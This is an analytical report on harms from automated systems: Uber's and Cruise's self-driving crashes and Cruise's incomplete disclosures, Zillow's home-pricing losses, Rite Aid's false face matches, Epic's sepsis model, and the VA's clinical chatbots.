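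The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, also left safety assessments voluntary. It invited developers to submit them but did not require or approve them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and that Arizona have experts review an application before any testing. It also criticised Arizona for not introducing such a process in the 20 months after Herzberg died.

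### Whether the operator took the blame for others

In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged none of the managers who had chosen the braking rules or removed the second operator.

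Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could have stopped the car at any moment, and she knew the rule against phones. She also told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

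Herzberg's death depended on both the inattention of the car's operator and Uber's engineering choices, and correcting any one of these would probably have prevented it. She would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Volvo's emergency brake had been on. Uber also ran the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions, and that version began braking more than four seconds before impact.

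Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the car. One reason may be that she broke a clear rule, while Arizona had almost no rules that applied to her managers. That made her easier to convict, but it doesn't make her managers less at fault. The claim that she absorbed the blame is right about the prosecution, but she was also at fault.

Uber's own conduct is harder to classify as negligent or reckless. The NTSB found that the company "did not adequately recognize" the risk of complacency, which describes negligence. But Uber had plenty of warning about jaywalkers and phone use from its own operators and disciplinary records, and continuing to test without a second operator or a working emergency brake was closer to recklessness. Uber also had an incentive to cut the second operator, since doing so allowed more cars on the road. The NTSB's findings could not settle the question in court,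 because the agency does not decide legal fault and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

### The collision in San Francisco

By June 2022, Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, was charging passengers for driverless rides. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a junction against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The police later judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

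The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman at 18.6 mph, according to the technical analysis reported by Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then drove towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that the car was dragging someone.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it is dangerous when the car cannot distinguish a scraped door from a person under its wheels. The car could have travelled up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. It halted after about 20 feet only because it detected interference with a wheel.

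The next day Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". His view had some basis, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But the company now knew that its cars could drag a person, and it went on carrying passengers for another three weeks. Of Cruise's decisions about the cars themselves, this one comes closest to recklessness. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car stationary.

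### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with the disclosure. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator that January. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, who disputed parts of Cruise's account, or examine the safety of the cars.

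An engineering director at Cruise posted on an internal channel at 3.45 a.m. on 3 October that the car had moved after hitting the pedestrian. Three hours later, senior executives discussed at a meeting that the car had dragged her. By then Cruise was telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Executives decided not to correct the statement, and the press office kept repeating it that afternoon.

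Officials learned different amounts from Cruise, depending on which agency they worked for.

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received or clearly saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed during the meeting and nobody mentioned the dragging | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | The video had technical problems, and officials say they never saw the dragging | 13 October |
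| San Francisco transport, fire and police officials | The video played properly, and Cruise confirmed the second movement when they asked | That afternoon |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned an analyst and did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

Cruise's staff said they had intended to "let the video speak for itself". This could work when the video was clear, as at the San Francisco meeting, where officials noticed the second movement and questioned Cruise about it. But when the video failed at other meetings, nobody told officials about the second movement.

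Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked about the car's movements after the impact, so Cruise could not reasonably claim the subject had never come up. In the preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case somebody asked, and after the NHTSA meeting it marked the question "[Not discussed]" in its notes.

Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it filed with NHTSA on the first day, although the instructions required an account of events after a crash as well as the crash itself. A paralegal filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review and stated that there were no updates. Cruise added a sentence about "pulling the individual forward" only in the third report, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

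### Why the disclosure failed

Cruise's engineering and its honesty need to be assessed on different evidence. Errors in the collision software and the pull-over rule caused the dragging, but they did not cause Cruise staff to stay silent in a meeting. A full account at nine the next morning would not have reduced the woman's injuries, though it could have helped regulators judge sooner whether the other cars were safe.

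Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Early news reports had wrongly suggested that the Cruise car alone had hit the woman, and executives became so intent on correcting this that they treated the dragging as secondary. Different employees attended each briefing, and some did not know the car had moved again after the impact until they saw the video.

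Cruise also had a commercial reason to play down the dragging. It wanted to expand in San Francisco, and the director of the Department of Motor Vehicles was due at its offices that morning to discuss a larger fleet. Some employees later recalled hearing that a colleague at the briefing was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what Cruise did in its meetings.

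The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The strongest support for this is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video within hours. But the conclusion does not cover the press, which Cruise continued to mislead after its executives knew the truth. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This evidence suggests that Cruise was willing to hand over the facts but hoped that nobody would look at them closely.

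### The penalties and General Motors' withdrawal

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. Nine senior figures left, including Vogt, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce, as Carscoops reported.

Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage than the fines, which totalled about $2.1 million and were small beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. In early 2024 Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million from the utilities commission and had offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The two sides settled for $112,500. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and its agreement with prosecutors added $500,000.

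General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. The collision cannot fully explain the decision, because robotaxis were already expensive before it. But the suspension halted Cruise's growth while its costs continued, and gave its rivals more than a year's lead. The company's silence, which was meant to protect its expansion, contributed to the loss of the business.

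### Waymo under similar pressure

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was competing for the same passengers. In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo has since become the largest American robotaxi operator, which makes it a useful comparison for testing whether commercial pressure alone caused what happened at Uber and Cruise.

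Waymo's own researchers compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt. Waymo later published figures covering 127 million miles to September 2025, which show roughly 90 per cent fewer serious crashes. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

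The main weakness is that Waymo employees carried out or helped with all of this research. The comparison also depends on estimating how often people would crash on the same streets, and people fail to report many minor crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is still fairly strong, but deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 80 million miles, so they would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles.

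A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles whose software could drive them into chains and gates. That autumn NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Crash statistics don't include these violations if the car hits nobody. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases, some of them after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

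The same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. If so, it responded very differently from Uber's car in Tempe, which held off braking for a second and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Waymo's record shows that a company can expand quickly in this market without a breakdown like Cruise's, but it does not establish that Waymo has a better safety culture. The public knows what Uber's supervisors failed to review and what Cruise's lawyers wrote to one another because investigators obtained the records after someone was killed or badly hurt. Outsiders have no comparable records of how Waymo's managers discussed the school buses before the recall.

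## Zillow's home-buying model

Zillow, an American property-listings company, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses at prices based on a computer forecast, repaired them and resold them. It opened in April 2018 and closed in November 2021, after Zillow had overpaid for thousands of houses. Many of the people who sold to Zillow did well out of the sale, and its shareholders and staff bore most of the losses, whereas the harm in the earlier cases fell on benefit claimants, parents and pedestrians.

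### From an estimate to a cash offer

Zillow's website shows a "Zestimate" for each home, an algorithm's estimate of its current market value. Zillow told investors that its experience with such models would give it an advantage as a buyer. According to a complaint by Zillow's shareholders, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), Zillow based its cash offers on an algorithm and the judgement of specialist pricing analysts. Contractors then renovated each house, and Zillow put it back on the market.

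Zillow planned to make only a small profit on each house and to sell a large number of them. Zillow Group (2026) explained in a petition to the US Supreme Court that higher margins would have led homeowners to sell elsewhere.

A model can be accurate enough for estimates on a website but too inaccurate for a company to use when buying houses. If it values a $380,000 house at $400,000, someone browsing the site loses nothing and will probably ask an agent before acting on the estimate. If Zillow buys the house for $400,000, it loses $20,000 before paying for repairs, and it may need several good purchases to make that back.

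Buying also requires a harder prediction than the Zestimate, which estimates what a house is worth today. Zillow Offers had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later, so it had to forecast the housing market as well as value the house. Mistakes about individual houses, such as an unnoticed leak or an unusually good view, partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but overestimating future market prices makes nearly every offer too high.

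### Why the accepted offers are the worst ones

Even a model that is right on average will lead a company to overpay for houses if sellers can refuse its offers. Homeowners accept the high offers and turn down the low ones, keeping the house or selling it elsewhere, so the company ends up with the houses it overvalued.

Suppose that offers err by a normally distributed amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the house's value, and that owners sell only when the offer is at least the true value. Half the offers then lead to a purchase. The average overpayment on those purchases is the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution:

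5% × √(2/π) ≈ 5% × 0.80 ≈ 4.0%

On a $400,000 house, that is about $16,000. If the standard deviation is 8 per cent, the average overpayment rises to 6.4 per cent, or about $25,500, although the model still does not overvalue houses on average. The table also gives the results when managers move every offer below or above the model's price.

| Standard deviation of the error | Change to the model's price | Owners who accept | Average overpayment on purchases |
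|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 8% | None | 50% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 5% lower | 16% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 7% higher | 92% | 7.8% |

Lower offers reduce the loss on each house but don't eliminate it, and most owners refuse them. Adding 7 per cent to offers nearly doubles both the number of purchases and the overpayment on each, so the total overpayment is about 3.6 times as large.

These figures assume that every owner knows the house's exact value and will not accept less. They also leave out fees, repairs and the cost of reselling. In practice, some owners accept less for a quick and certain sale. If all owners accepted offers as low as 5 per cent below the true value, the average overpayment in the first row would fall to 1.4 per cent. The effect would also be weaker if owners misjudged their house's value. But owners often know about defects that are missing from a model's data, such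 as a damp basement, so assuming that they know the value is less far-fetched than it sounds.

This effect is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors goes ahead, follows the same principle.

### The write-downs and the closure

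On 18 October 2021 Zillow confirmed that it had paused buying and blamed a backlog of renovations. Within two weeks, KeyBanc analysts reported that Zillow had listed 66 per cent of its homes for less than it had paid. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Bloomberg then reported that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. Zillow announced the closure the next day, 2 November.

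Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million that quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, so the total could reach $569 million. According to the shareholders' complaint, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 houses, which presumably include those later purchases. On that total, the average loss would be about $31,600 a house, or 8 per cent of the $400,000 that Zillow was asking per house in the bulk sale.

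The company also said it would cut a quarter of its workforce. Michigan Public reported that it had more than 6,400 employees and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported roughly 8,000, so the cut would be about 1,600 to 2,000 jobs.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, mainly blamed forecasting. He told investors that Zillow had been unable to predict prices "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a second reason, that the business would need too much capital to reach the size at which it could make steady profits. Zillow also admitted to serious problems planning its capacity, which had left houses waiting for repairs.

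Zillow's pace of buying made each forecasting error more expensive. The company could not be sure how good an offer had been until it resold the house, three to six months later. At the third quarter's rate of about 3,200 purchases a month, it would buy between 9,700 and 19,400 houses before it learned the result of the first purchase. A smaller operation using the same model would have found the same error with far less money at stake.

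### Whether managers overrode the model to buy more

Barton's explanation doesn't mention that Zillow often didn't offer the price its model produced, which the shareholders consider essential. *Brief in Opposition* (2026), by the shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman, alleges that Zillow kept losing houses to rivals' offers and began a secret programme, Project Ketchup, in March 2021 to catch up with them. Under it, managers added "overlays" of up to 7 per cent to the algorithm's price. Zillow had told investors it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month, and its purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the overlays began.

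The complaint alleges that the same programme caused the repair backlog. Zillow cut the amount of work it gave contractors and the rates it paid them, and many took on fewer jobs or refused new ones. Unrepaired houses piled up, costing money to hold and exposing Zillow to any fall in house prices.

In August 2021 Zillow told investors that better pricing models had helped it buy so many homes, but did not mention the overlays. *Zillow Group, Inc*, a page by Kessler Topaz, another of the shareholders' law firms, calls the business a "reckless and undisclosed bet". The complaint draws on information from former employees, but no court has tested its claims at trial.

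Zillow does not deny that it adjusted the model's prices, but its petition gives a different reason. It says house prices had been rising so fast that the unadjusted model would have offered owners too little. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, the adjustments overshot. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) adds that the company's models had improved, though not by enough, and that it never promised perfect forecasts. It also points out that analysts had reported Zillow's forecasting trouble seven times before without affecting the share price.

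The jump in purchases fits both accounts. If the model was already right on average, a 7 per cent overlay would raise the share of owners who accept from 50 to 92 per cent, as in the table. If the model was 7 per cent too low because prices had risen faster than it estimated, the same overlay would raise that share from 8 to 50 per cent, and Zillow would be correcting an error. Internal records of how managers set the overlays would help to show which account is right. Overlays based on recent resale prices would support Zillow's account, while overlays based on the shortfall against the volume target would support the shareholders'.

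Even on Zillow's account, its August statement gave investors incomplete information. An investor who believed that a better model had doubled purchases would judge the risk differently after learning that managers had been adding up to 7 per cent to the model's prices.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

The lawsuit is about whether Zillow misled investors. It covers people who bought shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. In August 2024 the district court let them sue as a group, and the Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025) upheld that decision. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes the appeal judges' view that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired". The judges were deciding only whether the case could go ahead as a class action, not whether Zillow had committed fraud.

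The Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the deal. If the judge approves it, the trial set for September 2027 will not take place, and the public may never learn how managers chose the overlays.

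### Model, management or market

Zillow's rivals bought houses with similar models in the same market, so their results help to separate Zillow's mistakes from bad luck. They were outbidding Zillow before March 2021, and when Zillow paused buying in October, they announced that they were still buying. Those announcements were partly advertising, and a company can stay in business while overpaying for houses. But Zillow was the only large buyer to quit that autumn, so a slowdown that affected every buyer cannot be the whole reason it did.

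Zillow's rivals had a much harder year in 2022, as mortgage rates rose and house prices began to fall. Opendoor, the largest of them, reported a net loss of more than $900 million for the third quarter, and Redfin closed its home-buying business that November. Zillow's view that the business was too volatile therefore looks better now than it did in 2021. By leaving early, Zillow avoided holding a large stock of houses when prices fell.

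The size of the losses also suggests that some mixture of overlays and slowing prices added to what an imprecise model would have cost anyway. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 5 per cent, selection alone would produce an average overpayment of 4 per cent, about half of Zillow's rough average of 8 per cent. To reach 8 per cent without any other cause, the standard deviation would have to be about 10 per cent. Barton said the error rate had been as high as 7 per cent in some instances, and the overlays also went up to about 7 per cent. The comparison is loose, because write-downs of this type usually allow for selling costs too.

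Managers decided how much to add to the offers and how many houses to buy before the resale results came in, and these decisions made an ordinary forecasting error dangerous. A volume target encouraged these decisions, because a manager who lowered offers in July to protect Zillow's money would have bought fewer houses and fallen further short of the target.

### Who gained and who lost

Many owners who sold to Zillow in 2021 gained, because it paid them more than their houses would fetch a few months later. Much of the half-billion dollars Zillow wrote off had gone to them. Investors who bought its unwanted houses at a discount may also have gained. House-hunters in the same cities probably lost a little, because they were bidding against a company that paid too much.

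The staff had less control over the outcome than the executives but lost more. Jeremy Wacksman, one of the three executives sued by shareholders, is now Zillow's chief executive.

Shareholders lost the most money. The share price fell about 23.5 per cent after the closure, from roughly $87. Across some 245 million publicly traded shares, that is a paper loss of around $5 billion, nearly nine times the largest estimate of the write-downs. Investors had therefore also lowered their expectations for the business's growth, which gives some support to Zillow's argument that the closure itself caused most of the fall.

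The settlement returns only about 4 per cent of that sum, before lawyers' fees. Insurance will cover about $48 million of the settlement. Zillow Group (2026) recorded the remaining $165 million as a cost in the third quarter of 2026, which accounts for all of that quarter's $158 million net loss. The company's current shareholders are in effect paying its former ones, though some people belong to both groups.

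Zillow comes close to Cipolla's helpless type, since it lost money while many of the people it dealt with gained. It also had a strong reason to stop, because the losses from its bad offers appeared in its own accounts within months. Robodebt's officials had no such early financial reason to stop, because the people who received false debts paid for them first and the government didn't have to pay until years later.

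## Face recognition at Rite Aid and chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

Like Robodebt's officials, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had little early financial warning of problems. When its face recognition system mistook customers for shoplifters, the customers suffered the consequences and staff often recorded nothing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also had no way to count errors when its clinical staff began using chatbots to draft medical notes.

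### How Rite Aid picked out suspects

Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its stores from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company over it on 19 December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them at trial.

In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid built a database of "persons of interest", mostly people it believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. Their pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes driving licences. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their images indefinitely.

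Cameras photographed every customer who came in, and the software compared each face with the database and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent employees' phones an alert with the two pictures and an instruction. The alert usually left out the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

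The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. For people listed as potentially violent, staff had to call the police immediately. Staff were supposed to act only if they believed the match was right.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose one in 10,000 people who enter a store is on the list, and the system recognises 90 per cent of listed people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else. For every 10,000 visitors, it will produce an average of 0.9 true alerts and about 10 false ones (9,999 × 0.001). That is about 11 false alerts for each true one, so an alert has only an 8 per cent chance of being right. A vendor could still truthfully advertise the system as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it correctly raises no alert for nearly all visitors.

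| Listed people per 10,000 visitors | False-match rate | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 1% |

These rates are invented because Rite Aid never measured its own. They show why a store needs to know what share of its alerts are wrong and can't judge the system by its error rate per visitor. That share depends heavily on how many people on its list come in.

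A longer list also makes false matches more likely. If two different faces have a one-in-ten-million chance of matching, a customer compared with 10,000 listed faces has about a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match. With 50,000 faces, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. Adding people who live far away is particularly wasteful, because they will rarely visit the store but their pictures can still falsely match a customer who does.

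Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system generated more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. Staff in the Bronx uploaded one picture in May 2020 that produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 per cent of the company's total for those weeks. Over 99 per cent of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

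### What Rite Aid did not check

Rite Aid piloted face recognition in a few stores but did not measure the false-alert rate before expanding. An internal presentation in favour of the expansion mentioned only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

Rite Aid had sensible rules for pictures, which called for even lighting, a face square to the camera and no glasses. Staff regularly broke these rules, partly because the cameras took their worst pictures at night, when many of the suspected crimes happened. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were not good enough. The vendor had warned Rite Aid that an enrolment without a good photograph was useless.

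Rite Aid's policy also called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never confirmed that employees had received any. The course materials covered how to use the app and add people to the list, but barely mentioned that a match could be wrong. Employees were told to call out the listed person's name before asking them to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. An untrained employee comparing two blurred pictures is a weak safeguard against false matches, especially since people tend to trust automated results (automation bias).

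Some employees went further than the instructions in their alerts. When told to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded watching them.

The first vendor's system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's system did, and Rite Aid required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but they skipped about two-thirds of them. Employees still logged thousands of false matches in eight months, so the company had a good indication of the problem but did not know what share of alerts were wrong.

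### Whom staff stopped

Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset. In another store, the system matched a Black woman with a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake. Other customers complained that staff had accused them of shoplifting in front of their children or employers. The FTC does not say how many people staff wrongly stopped in total.

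The errors probably affected some groups more than others. Alerts with low confidence scores, which were more likely to be false, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. They were also more common when the listed person had a typically female name. The evidence is indirect because staff recorded too few outcomes to compare error rates properly.

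Rite Aid's choice of stores added to the imbalance. About 80 per cent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but those areas had only about 40 per cent of the stores with face recognition. Stores elsewhere were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Rite Aid had prioritised "urban" stores and those near public transport, and it never considered how this would affect different racial groups.

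### The vendors' disclaimers and the five-year ban

Rite Aid bought the technology from two vendors, asked neither for test results, and did not test it itself. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification and gave no warranty of accuracy. The second vendor labelled each match "probable" in its alerts and advised discretion. A disclaimer may protect a vendor from a claim by its customer, but it is also a sign to the customer that someone other than the vendor will have to test the product.

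In the FTC's press release, Samuel Levine, the head of its consumer protection bureau, called Rite Aid's use of the systems "reckless". The complaint makes the weaker allegation that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable measures, which is closer to negligence. Negligence fits the early years better, when the company may not have thought about false matches at all. Later it had customers' complaints and its own employees' records. One executive told a vendor that a single picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day. That picture carried an instruction to contact the police. If the allegations are true, continuing after that without measuring the error rate was reckless.

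Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a limited pilot that had ended more than three years earlier, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. Most of the chain's stores never had the system, but it ran for eight years, which is long for a pilot, and companies normally use a pilot to measure whether a product works.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. It also requires the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms derived from them. If Rite Aid wants to use a similar system after the ban, it must test the system under realistic conditions before deployment and every year afterwards, measuring whether errors vary by race, sex or age. These tests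 amount to external validation, which Rite Aid could have carried out in its original pilot.

The order did not include a fine, and it soon had little left to apply to. *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reported that the chain had shut its last 89 stores after a second bankruptcy. Rite Aid first filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC's complaint, so the case did not cause the company's financial trouble.

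### Epic's sepsis model

Rite Aid's vendors promised nothing about accuracy, but Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to American hospitals, published accuracy figures for its sepsis model. Those figures turned out to be a poor guide to how well the model worked elsewhere. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

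Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so guessing at random would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they chose, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

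Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the score, but it also means that a hospital could not tell from Epic's published figures how well the model would work on its own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure.

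One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a warning sign. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on their suspicions. Such predictions look accurate when tested on old records but tell doctors little they don't already know. Epic had also tested its model against a definition of sepsis that was not based on patients' clinical condition.

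Epic released a second version in 2022 to correct these faults, and hospitals can now adjust it to fit data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
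| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders measured. Most alerts are still false because few patients have the condition, the same problem as in the shoplifting example. Staff have to deal with roughly 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

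Hospitals still have to test the new version themselves. The threshold score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this limitation excluded about 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

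The hospitals in the study were already acting on the new model's alerts, which may have changed whom doctors tested and treated, and so made the model look more accurate. The study also did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive. The 2021 study did not show that the first version had killed anyone, since doctors also look for sepsis without the software.

Even so, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. By then its poor results had been public for four years, and a better version had existed for nearly three. Some of these organisations may have tested the old version on their own patients and found it good enough. But hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them, so many probably don't know how well it works for their patients.

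### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

A hospital can compare a sepsis model's prediction with what later happened to the patient. Errors in a chatbot's free text are harder to measure, and a hospital can more easily start using a chatbot without deciding what it is for.

The VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT, which they can use with patients' information. A doctor enters clinical information and a prompt, such as a request to summarise a patient's care, and can copy the result into the medical record. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app. The department's inspectors counted 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

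The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes how the department managed this. Inspectors began on 14 October 2025, paused for over three weeks during a government shutdown, and held their last interview on 2 February 2026. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the technology office. They published their final report on 11 June.

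The VA Office of Inspector General thought the risk serious enough to warn the department before finishing its review. In January it reported in a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. Two small teams, one with three staff, ran the service's AI work through an informal partnership.

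As an example of the risk, the inspectors cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes. About 1.5 per cent of the sentences contained invented material, and 44 per cent of those errors were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the serious errors fell at random, about one 20-sentence note in eight would contain one. Errors probably cluster, so the true share would be lower. The study did not test the VA's tools, and a different prompt can change the error rate, but the results show why a hospital would want to measure the error rate of its own tools.

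### The search-engine comparison and the note-taking pilot

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The report does not list those safeguards. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the individual doctor or nurse.

That leader had some support from the White House budget office, which told agencies in a 2025 memorandum to remove unnecessary bureaucracy that held back AI. But the memorandum also required safeguards in proportion to the risk, and minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses such as patient diagnosis and treatment. The department did not classify its chat tools as high-impact, so those precautions did not apply.

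Leaders justified this by comparing the chat tools to a search engine, an analogy the inspectors called flawed. A search engine finds a page that a doctor can read and judge, whereas a chatbot writes new text. If the chatbot adds an allergy that the patient never mentioned, the doctor has no source page to check, and the next doctor will find the allergy in the patient's record.

A better argument for the department is that a doctor checks each draft, so the chatbot is not the main basis for any decision. The inspectors made a similar argument about their own use of Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They said this was not high-impact because they did not base decisions on it. However, they used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested, then compared the output with the original documents. The VA offered its clinicians tips on writing prompts but did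 not test or select the prompts they shared.

The VA's treatment of Ambient AI Scribe, which it is piloting, also weakens the argument. The scribe listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the note, and most of the clinical prompts that staff shared for the chat tools did much the same job. A doctor checks the scribe's draft too, yet the VA classified the scribe as high-impact. The scribe's safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of possible harms, monitoring, staff training and a way to collect feedback.

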